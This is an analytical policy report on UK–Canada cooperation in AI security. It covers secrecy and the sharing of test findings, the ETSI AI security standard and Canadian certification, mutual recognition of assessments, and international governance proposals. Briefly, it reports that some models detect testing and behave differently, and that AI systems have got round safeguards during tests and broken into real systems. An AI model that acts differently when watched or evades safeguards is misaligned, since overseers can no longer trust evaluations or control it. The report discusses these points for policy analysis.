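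The timing of the attacks gave officials in London and Ottawa good reason to compare what they saw first, how they decided what to shut down, and which services they could keep running. It does not show that the same people attacked both governments. Britain had kept payments going while its websites were offline, and Canada had restored its permit system within days. The recovery times are not a fair test of either government, because the damage to the two systems may have been very different.

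The NCSC stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not depend on new weaknesses. The Canadian government said much the same, adding that AI helps attackers find and use known flaws more quickly. If so, the most useful lessons may be about installing updates faster without breaking the services people rely on. Officials could share most of these lessons openly, including with countries outside Five Eyes.

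### Candour and public scrutiny

A secret channel is most valuable while a danger is ongoing. It also makes mistakes easier to admit, because an official will more readily tell a trusted colleague that an alarm failed, or that a minister ignored a warning, than write it in a public report. Companies may also be more open if they trust both governments to keep information about their models from rivals.

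Information can easily stay secret after it has stopped being dangerous. Under British freedom of information law, officials can refuse to release anything that came from GCHQ or relates to it, without weighing the public interest. Canadian officials must withhold whatever another government gave them in confidence, unless that government agrees to its release or has already made it public. A test result that a journalist might eventually have obtained from the UK institute could therefore become almost impossible to get once it has passed through the intelligence agencies.

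Some people outside government departments can still examine classified work. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees GCHQ, and Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can review security work in any federal department. But these bodies cover many other subjects and may lack the expertise to judge whether a model was tested properly. Academics with that expertise usually cannot see the classified tests. If testers gave a model too few attempts and wrongly concluded that it was harmless, both governments might rely on that conclusion for months.

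Five Eyes also leaves out capable partners. Six of the ten founding members of the international network of AI institutes are outside the alliance: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. According to the UK Government's announcement of its agreement with Australia, the UK institute shares best practice with other countries through the network, but a warning sent on Five Eyes channels would not reach these six members without the originator's consent. A water company in Nairobi may use the same control software as one in Toronto and so need the same warning. Britain and Canada would also receive less information, because countries that receive no warnings have less reason to share what they find. Singapore led the network's tests of fraud by AI agents, so it might well spot something the allies had missed.

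Time limits would resolve part of the conflict. The two governments could keep a flaw secret until the developer had issued a fix, then share it with the wider network and later with the public, unless an official gave a specific reason to wait. Proposals at the UN for public reporting of serious AI incidents would also encourage disclosure. The UK institute's account of its own July incident is a good precedent, since it explained in detail what went wrong without giving attackers much help.

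The governments have less reason to hide how well the exchange itself works. They could publish how many findings they share each year and how long a finding takes, on average, to get from one institute to the other. Publishing those figures would let Parliament see whether the channel was in use while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

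## How common security standards could work

A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know what the seller has done to secure it. A technical standard is a written set of requirements that many organisations agree to use, so buyers don't have to write their own or take the seller's word.

Committees of engineers, officials and academics write most standards. ISO covers almost every industry and the IEC covers electrical technology, and they publish international AI standards together. Each country has one member in ISO. Britain's is BSI (the British Standards Institution) and Canada's is the Standards Council of Canada. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, also lets companies, universities and government departments join directly.

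Countries help draft international standards through national "mirror committees". In Canada, specialists at the CSA Group, a standards organisation, do this for information technology. They also decide whether a finished standard suits Canada, as they did with an ISO/IEC standard on AI governance.

Someone then has to check that companies follow the standard. The Standards Council of Canada's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI* calls this check *conformity assessment* and uses *accreditation* for formal recognition that the checker is competent. The Council accredits certifiers in Canada, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does so in Britain.

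Most standards are voluntary, but companies may find them hard to avoid. A hospital can refuse to buy a system that does not meet a standard, or write the standard into the contract so that the supplier is liable for failing to meet it. An insurer can charge more to firms that ignore it. Parliament can make it compulsory, or let companies use it as evidence that they have met a broader legal duty.

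Britain has already made parts of one voluntary security code law. The government published the code, which covers internet-connected household devices, in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a European standard two years later. ETSI also wrote a test method to make different laboratories' results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. Since April 2024 British law has required manufacturers to follow some of the code's main points, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords.

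### The British code and the ETSI standard

The British government has started down the same route with AI. In May 2024 it proposed a code that built on guidelines from the NCSC, which Canada's Cyber Centre had endorsed. The science department, DSIT, received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, and 80% of respondents supported the plan. The resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary and applies to organisations that build or run AI systems, but not to academics whose systems are only for research.

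DSIT (2025) promised to submit the code to ETSI and then update it to match the resulting standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025. It then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries before upgrading the text to a full European Standard, EN 304 223 (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026).

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The deadline also applied to BSI, because it stayed in the European standards system after Brexit. Estonia's standards body had adopted the text by the end of 2025. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so meeting the standard does not by itself show that a company complies with EU law.

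ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles and 72 provisions, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

One of the cases in ETSI's accompanying guide is a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments. The company that builds such a chatbot has to do the following, among other things:

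- Analyse how someone might attack it. The analysis should include *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- Give it only the access to other systems that it needs. It might need the appointments calendar but not every patient's full record.
- Record where any public training data came from and how the company used it.
- Test its security before release, and publish a policy for people who want to report a flaw.
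- Prepare and test plans for handling an incident and recovering from it.

For its part, the hospital must test the chatbot before using it, log what the system and its users do, and explain to patients how it will use and store their data.

Some important safeguards are only recommendations. Developers "should" use independent security testers and "should" repeat the tests after a major update, so a company could meet every requirement without hiring an outside tester. Other provisions are compulsory but vague. One requires systems to be able to withstand attacks designed to fool AI, but no current system withstands all of them, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough. ETSI has a separate specification on how to assess systems against the standard, and the two countries would need something like it before they could trust each other's certificates.

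### Canada's programme and the international standards

Canada has made more progress in certifying organisations than in certifying AI systems. The Standards Council began work on data governance in 2019 with about 220 experts from government, industry, civil society, Indigenous organisations and universities, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*. The Council later piloted certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI.

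In 2025 the Council accredited MHM Advisory as its first certifier for that standard. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, explains that the standard requires an organisation to have a policy, assigned roles and risk controls, and that certifiers do not assess individual tools. A certified Toronto company has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but its chatbot might still be easy to attack.

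The Standards Council of Canada (2024) also began developing accreditation for bodies that would check AI systems themselves. It expected such standards to support the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which has since lapsed. Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026), writing for Canadian lawyers, interpret the government's June 2026 strategy as a decision not to legislate comprehensively, so certification will remain largely voluntary.

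The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises new money for the Council's AI programme, partly to help Canadian products reach foreign markets. It also announces a Canada Trusted AI Certification to help buyers identify trustworthy products. The government does not appear to have published the certification's requirements yet, so officials could use the partnership to build the ETSI requirements into the scheme from the start. Changing the scheme after companies had paid for certificates would be much harder.

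Other ISO/IEC standards give the two countries some common ground, including a shared vocabulary for AI and ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. ETSI refers to both. ISO/IEC 42005, added in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system might affect people, according to a list published by Mondaq. None of these standards sets a security test for a particular AI product.

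### Identical, interoperable or recognised

Two countries' standards are *identical* when both adopt the same text. They are *interoperable* when the texts may differ but experts have worked out which requirements correspond, so a company can use much of the same evidence to show that it meets both. ETSI has already matched its requirements with the EU's AI Act and with American and Singaporean guidance.

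Under *mutual recognition of test results*, Britain would accept a Canadian laboratory's report that a product met British requirements, and Canada would do the same for British laboratories. The countries could agree to this even if their standards differed. Their trade agreement already has a protocol under which approved bodies in one country can test certain goods, such as toys and electrical equipment, against the other's rules. Even if the standards were identical, a government might refuse recognition because it doubted that foreign laboratories tested as strictly as its own.

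In the Cabinet Office's version of the October statement, the governments want interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. Recognising a practice is much vaguer than recognising a test result. An official could recognise a practice by mentioning it in a guidance document, without sparing any company a second test.

### A Toronto company and a British hospital

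Suppose a Toronto company wants to sell its appointments chatbot to a British hospital. Canadian customers already expect it to meet a Canadian standard with 35 requirements, and the hospital wants it to meet a British one with 40. Thirty requirements are the same in both standards. These numbers are invented, and in practice some requirements would take far longer to check than others.

| | No recognition | Interoperable requirements | Full mutual recognition |
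|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of evidence the company prepares | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| Checks by the Canadian assessor | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Checks by a British assessor | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Hospital tests the chatbot before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If neither country recognises the other's assessments, the company goes through both. It might describe its protection against data poisoning once for the Canadian assessor and again, in a different format, for the British one. It also pays both assessors, which a large supplier would hardly notice but a firm with 20 employees might find too expensive.

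With interoperable requirements, the company prepares one set of evidence for each of the 30 matching requirements. It needs five more sets for Canada and ten more for Britain, or 45 in all. This cuts preparation by 40%, but the British assessor still has to examine everything and may reach a different conclusion from the same documents.

In the last column, the countries have both interoperable requirements and mutual recognition. The Canadian assessor checks the ten extra British requirements along with the rest, and the hospital accepts the report. Britain could go further and accept the Canadian standard in place of its own, which would remove those ten checks and whatever protection they gave the hospital.

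Even with full recognition, the hospital would still have work to do. A Canadian laboratory cannot know how the chatbot will behave when it is connected to a particular hospital's booking system, or whether staff will read the logs. The company would still have to follow British data protection law and, depending on the advice the chatbot gives, the rules for medical devices. Health service managers also have reason to watch suppliers closely. In 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to the cancellation of thousands of appointments and operations. NHS England has since written to suppliers about plans to engage with them more directly on cyber security, according to HTN.

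The main risk of mutual recognition is that a careless assessor in one country can let a weak product into both. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and Deuber, questions whether several of the EU's existing procedures are suitable for AI at all. Britain and Canada could find out how far to trust each other's assessments by having a laboratory in each country assess the same chatbot and comparing the reports. If only one laboratory passed it, the two countries would need to fix the test method before recognising any certificates. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), at the University of Toronto, has already included opportunities for bilateral work in a report for Canada's Standards Council.

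### Protecting a system or judging its danger

ETSI treats AI security as a branch of cyber security. Its standard covers protecting an AI system from people who want to steal it, corrupt it or make it misbehave. The UK and Canadian governments use the term more broadly, to include protecting people from the system itself.

These aims need different standards. A developer could protect its model from theft, log every user and fix flaws quickly, and still release a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A chatbot that can only book appointments might be harmless to the public but very easy to hack.

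A standard for judging whether a frontier model is dangerous would have to specify which abilities to measure, how much help testers should give the model, and what result should delay a release. Researchers have made some progress on the first two, as the international network's guide shows, but there is no agreed limit for the third. Choosing one is partly a political decision, because people disagree about how much risk to accept in return for a useful model. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even with an agreed limit, test results might not show whether a model is dangerous.

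In November 2026, less than a month after the renewal, both countries promised to work on common standards. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Early lists of signatories left out the UK, but the Dutch government's list of nine countries includes both the UK and Canada. Both partners have therefore promised to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format.

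The declaration is a plan to write standards and contains no thresholds or test methods of its own. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The October statement does not specify which of these aims its "AI security standards" would serve. The governments want "broad uptake", which suggests they mean cyber security, since thousands of organisations run AI systems and only a few companies build frontier models. Cyber security is also where the two countries have a finished text to start from. But the rest of the statement is mostly about frontier AI, and in the 2024 partnership the governments promised to exchange information on standards for the safety of advanced systems. They may have left the phrase open so that officials could work on both.

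### Slow committees, powerful companies and limited leverage

Twenty-eight months passed between the British government's first call for comments and the deadline for European countries to adopt the standard. In that time, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete would have grown more than tenfold, even at the eight-month doubling rate that the UK institute first measured. The standards meant to support the EU's AI Act have also been slow to arrive. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, issued a guide to the Act's requirements while companies were still waiting for those standards.

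The delay matters less for basic protections. Organisations had to control access to their systems, keep an inventory and prepare for a breach long before chatbots existed, and they will still have to when the next model comes out. ETSI also had a usable specification ready within about three months of the British code, so nobody had to wait for the full European process. Most of the specification's provisions describe a result and leave the method open, so engineers can adopt new defences without waiting for a new edition. But this also makes the provisions vaguer, which makes the assessor's job harder.

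Certificates can also go out of date when a developer changes a model. A January 2026 specification from ETSI provides for repeated checks on systems that change over time, as CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* reports. That would help the British hospital, whose chatbot may change several times a year. Repeated checks would not be enough for frontier models, because a test may miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. For those models, the governments would do better to standardise how testers record and report their work, since those practices change slowly, and let the institutes update the tests.

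Large companies have more influence over standards because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years, which small firms, patients' groups and most hospitals cannot afford. Some business leaders are open about the commercial motive for shaping standards. CPA Ontario, an accountants' body, quotes the Canadian technology investor Jim Balsillie as telling firms to pursue "a sophisticated standard strategy" to protect their margins. CPA Ontario also wants accountants, who could earn fees from AI audits, to have a say in the standards.

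The ETSI standard lists documents from Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI among its sources. This shows that the drafters used industry's ideas, but it is weak evidence that companies captured the process. Companies do not have to follow those documents to meet the standard, and the sources also include guidance from British, American, German and Australian public bodies. British officials wrote the original code, and ETSI kept most of its provisions almost word for word. Even the provision that lets operators weigh the cost of security controls against their own tolerance for risk was already in the government's text.

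Committees need companies' knowledge, since a standard written without engineers might require something impossible. The two governments could balance the companies' influence by paying for hospital security staff, academics and small firms to take part. They could also publish the reasons for weakening or dropping a requirement. ETSI's standards are free to download, so outsiders can at least read what the committee decided, whereas ISO usually charges for its own.

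Limited leverage is the most serious of the three objections, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris declaration by 10 November, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but no government has explained how it would enforce the promises. Britain also wants international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would therefore have no such British law to support it at first.

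For ordinary security, the two countries can use their power as customers. A supplier that wants to sell to British hospitals or Canadian government departments has a reason to meet their requirements, wherever it is based. If the requirements match a European standard, the same work helps it sell in more than 30 other countries. An American developer may accept such requirements more readily than a rule specific to Britain and Canada.

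Purchasing power is much less useful against the dangers of frontier models. A hospital can reject an insecure chatbot, but it has no say over what a company in California trains or uses internally. Britain and Canada could refuse to buy from a developer that would not allow independent testing, but the developer might rather lose their business than risk delaying a release, and people in both countries would still be exposed to the model. The two governments can help write a good test of whether a model is dangerous, but they would need the United States or the companies themselves to ensure that developers act on the result.

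## How the partnership fits each country's AI diplomacy

Britain and Canada both want international rules for frontier AI, but they took different approaches in autumn 2026. Canada's Mark Carney signed a joint appeal with other leaders and began promoting a new international body. Britain's Andy Burnham did not sign the appeal, and offered to broker a worldwide agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a forum of large economies.

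### From Liverpool to the renewal

Burnham and Carney met in Liverpool on 16 September. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney meets with Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2026), they agreed to deepen cooperation on frontier technologies, including the safe and responsible development and use of AI. The British account, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2026), is vaguer, reporting that they agreed governments and technology companies should work together on shared concerns and online safety.

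Neither account mentions the institutes, and both give more space to defence. Canada had just applied to join the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European armed forces. In July it had become an observer in the fighter aircraft programme that Britain runs with Italy and Japan.

On 18 September Evan Solomon convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on AI safety. The governments' October statement does not name the ministers or report any decision, and no other official record seems to be public, so it is unclear whether a British minister attended. Five days after the meeting, Solomon described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

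*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the joint appeal that Carney signed, came out on 21 September, and Burnham addressed the UN General Assembly the next evening. Three weeks later, the two governments renewed the partnership. In the text issued by the Cabinet Office, they describe the renewal as the next step in "a series of recent actions by both countries". They mention Carney's signature and Burnham's G20 plan in consecutive paragraphs, but do not say that Britain supports the Call or that Canada supports the plan.

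### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland led the initiative. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders warn that AI systems have recently got round safeguards during tests and broken into real-world systems. They make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
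2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

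In the first request, the leaders ask companies for "mandatory" tests, which is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory for every developer, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws. Canada has no such law, so Carney was asking developers for something that Canada does not require. The leaders ask states only to "explore" the idea of the institution, the same cautious verb that Britain and Canada later used for coordinated evaluations.

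The list published that day had the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. Among the Five Eyes countries, only Australia and Canada had signed. The list included Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa, so the Call had support well beyond the rich countries that run most of the AI institutes.

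The Call stayed open to other leaders. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported on 22 September that the UK had not signed and that its government was under pressure to sign. There is no public sign that the UK had joined by early December.

The government does not appear to have given a reason either. Burnham came closest in the UN speech, when he promised that Britain's G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. This explains how the two efforts might fit together, but not why Britain could not pursue both.

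Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, suggested that the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States partly because the UK institute had special access to American models. But he saw no reason for this to stop Britain from signing the Call, and thought Britain could offer to broker an agreement with the US on how to apply it. This is his informed opinion, not the government's explanation.

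Britain has since endorsed some similar ideas. It joined the Paris declaration, and on 12 November it agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing, defence, AI security and international governance. Norway's prime minister is listed first on the Call, so Britain is at least willing to discuss the subject with one of the Call's main sponsors.

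### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, meant to make its development safe and give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it is a close American ally and also has ties to the European Union, China, India and Brazil. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the idea before the speech.

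The plan is also part of a wider argument about Britain's place in the world. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) began with the disruption that followed the Brexit vote ten years earlier and said that "Britain is back". Having made this promise, the government will want its own summit to end with an agreement, and might accept a weak one.

The leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Meanwhile, British officials have told companies that they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened to legislate if they do not get it, Hits Radio reported.

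The G20's main advantage is that it includes the US, China, France, Japan and India, none of which was on the Call's first list. But this also makes agreement harder, because Burnham would have to win over many governments that had not accepted even the Call's loose requests. Of the G20's 19 member countries, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye were on that list, with the European Commission signing for the EU.

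The G20 normally works by consensus, so one determined government can weaken or block a text. The other members can sometimes act without a government that objects, as they did in 2025, when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. Britain could try the same with AI, but principles for frontier models would be worth much less without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

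The timetable is also slow, with about fourteen months between Burnham's speech and the Manchester summit. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling in less than five months, it will grow at least sevenfold before the leaders meet. Detailed limits agreed by officials in spring 2027 could be out of date by November, so the G20 would do better to agree on how governments get access to models and report incidents.

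### Canada's technology stability board

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, Carney called the absence of global rules for AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). He was worried about the economy, biological threats, democracy and human dignity. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) adds that he proposed methods for monitoring AI and wanted countries to share lessons from incidents.

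Carney and Solomon have been promoting a "global technology stability board" abroad, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. Solomon argued on 3 December that the board was urgently needed, two days after Canada's defence minister confirmed that attackers had stolen government data. The Canadian government does not seem to have published a charter, a list of powers or a proposed membership. The best available guide to what the board might do is what Carney suggested in Shenzhen, which was to monitor AI and help countries learn from incidents.

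The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, while governor of the Bank of Canada and then of the Bank of England. The G20 created that board in 2009, after banks in several countries had collapsed or needed rescuing. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the US and China. They look for weaknesses that could spread between countries, coordinate their rules, and review whether members have done what they agreed to do.

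The board relies on its members to use their powers at home, because its charter creates no legal obligations. Each year, for example, it names the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital to absorb losses.

An AI board could work in a similar way. If testers in three countries found that a new model could break into the control systems of power stations, the board could compare their evidence and add the model to a list of those needing extra precautions. Members might then agree that energy companies should not connect the model to those systems until it had passed further tests. A year later, the board could check which governments had enforced this.

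The comparison with finance also shows the idea's main weakness. A bank needs permission to operate, and its regulator can inspect its books and make it raise more capital. Neither Britain nor Canada has such powers over frontier model developers, and joining a board would not change that. AI testers also have no agreed limit above which a model is too dangerous to release, whereas bank regulators have agreed ways to measure capital.

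A stability board can be useful before its members have all these powers. If it collected incident reports, a government that had just suffered an AI-assisted attack could find out whether others had seen the same methods. Canada said in November that organisations at home and abroad had found incidents similar to its own. The Canadian government would have benefited from hearing about them sooner, though that would have required only a reliable list of contacts, not a new institution.

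There is little public evidence of how much support the proposal has. Carney met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the day before the summit speech. According to EconoTimes, the Canadian account records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. This does not show that China supports the proposed board. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has at least supported part of the Canadian diagnosis. In August he warned that G20 countries lacked systems for managing the deployment of advanced AI models, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). The Financial Stability Board can already follow this up in the financial sector, and a new board would have to divide that work with it.

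Solomon used to be more sceptical about international rules. In remarks that CKOM reported, apparently from mid-2025, the minister said that constraints on AI had not worked internationally because the US and China did not want to accept them. The minister also said that rules would have to be built step by step, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. Solomon's support for the board is consistent with this, since Canada would be acting with others. But the objection about the US and China still applies.

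Britain wants the world to agree on principles, and Canada wants a permanent body. The two ideas could be combined, because the board could use the agreed principles as its standard for checking governments. Both plans also draw on the response to the financial crisis. The Prime Minister's Office quoted Burnham comparing the G20 plan with Britain's leadership during the crisis, and the G20 agreed to create the Financial Stability Board at its London summit in 2009. The Manchester summit could set up an AI board in the same way. But the two governments do not mention Canada's board in their October statement, and neither seems to have publicly endorsed the other's plan.

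### The American position

Hours before Burnham spoke, Donald Trump told the same assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to Hits Radio. Trump promised to encourage "super intelligence" and to have the Justice Department watch it closely.

American officials had made a milder version of this argument at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Michael Kratsios, the head of White House technology policy, said fewer rules were helping the American economy, The Logic reported. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said companies should be responsible for making sure their products were safe. Solomon replied that Canada would protect its citizens "on our own terms", and said the government would go ahead with its bills on privacy and online harms.

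The White House is also wary of any measure that could cause American companies to lose ground to Chinese ones. This is a fair objection to rules that bind only one side, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. Such an agreement would require governments to check what developers in both countries were doing. That would be hard while the two powers are moving further apart on AI, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates.

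The US government can also limit what its allies test, and it restricted access to American models twice in 2026. Britain's institute therefore needs American cooperation to get access to the most important models, while Britain is asking for global rules that the US president rejects.

Britain and the United States nevertheless started work on a new defence partnership on AI in September. A taskforce in the Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will work together on AI and *autonomy*, meaning machines that can operate with little human direction. The British government hopes this will help protect shipping lanes, airspace and other critical infrastructure. It announced the partnership along with the first launch of a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the visit to New York produced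 both the defence partnership and a push for global rules that Trump opposes.

In the defence partnership, British and American officials want to use AI to detect and deter enemies, while the British and Canadian institutes want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The defence partnership includes no promise of model access for the UK institute, but it shows that the Trump administration will work closely with an ally on AI when it expects a military benefit and does not have to accept an international regulator.

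Washington also has little reason to object to the UK–Canada partnership, which creates no new institution and imposes no duties on American companies. But for the same reason, the partnership gives Britain and Canada no influence over a company that refuses to cooperate.

Some experts would prefer not to wait for the US. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a discussion of the second International AI Safety Report at the British High Commission in Ottawa. Experts there argued that "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, should shape the rules together, and some feared that the US was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Such a coalition could set conditions for buying AI systems and share the cost of testing them, but it would have no legal authority over American laboratories.

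### First steps or substitutes

Supporters of bilateral agreements can argue that they are a practical way to begin. Two governments can agree on a text in weeks, while the G20 may need more than a year. The two governments can also find mistakes before many countries adopt them, and faults like those behind Singapore's low mathematics score are much easier to find in a small test than to correct in a global standard.

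Other countries can also adopt the results of a small project. The British government's security code for AI became the basis of a European standard within about a year, so no one had to persuade 30 countries to start drafting from nothing. This resembles Solomon's idea of assembling rules in steps. British ministers also see bilateral work as part of a larger effort. In a House of Lords debate on global AI governance in June 2026, a technology minister listed bilateral programmes alongside the G7, the United Nations and the AI summits.

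One argument against relying on bilateral agreements is that their number grows quickly. Linking ten countries in pairs takes 45 agreements, and linking 20 takes 190. Each can use different definitions and require its own meetings. Large countries might manage this, but a small institute would soon have more partners than its staff could handle. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding.

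Bilateral agreements can also leave out the countries that most need help. Britain and Canada gain more from working with each other than with a country that has no AI institute, so governments that choose their own partners may never choose such a country. Announcing an agreement also gives ministers a visible result, which can reduce the pressure to attempt anything harder.

The UK–Canada partnership has not replaced a wider agreement so far. Carney signed the Call three weeks before the renewal, and both countries joined the Paris declaration afterwards. Both can still join a larger scheme, since neither government gave anything up or promised to work only with the other. The partnership detracts from wider cooperation mainly by taking up officials' and testers' time.

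The risk of duplication is greater for Britain. In 2026 it agreed texts covering AI security with Australia, Canada and Norway, all of which had signed the Call. If each text led to separate meetings, British testers might have to explain the same method three times. Britain could avoid most of this repetition by using the international network of institutes, which it coordinates, though Norway is not one of the network's ten founding members.

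There is also little evidence that the partnership is a step towards wider rules. In the October statement, the two governments do promise to identify priorities for "common, international" security standards. But they do not invite other countries to join, promise to publish a shared test or commit to bringing a proposal to the G20. The 2024 partnership also has no known pairwise test that other countries could have copied.

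The partnership covers only part of the Call's second request. Britain and Canada have promised to work on standards and exchange information about risks. They have not agreed to report serious incidents to each other, and the October statement does not provide for access to testing for other regions. Kenya, for example, signed the Call and helped found the network of institutes, but it would receive nothing from this partnership unless the two governments chose to share the results.
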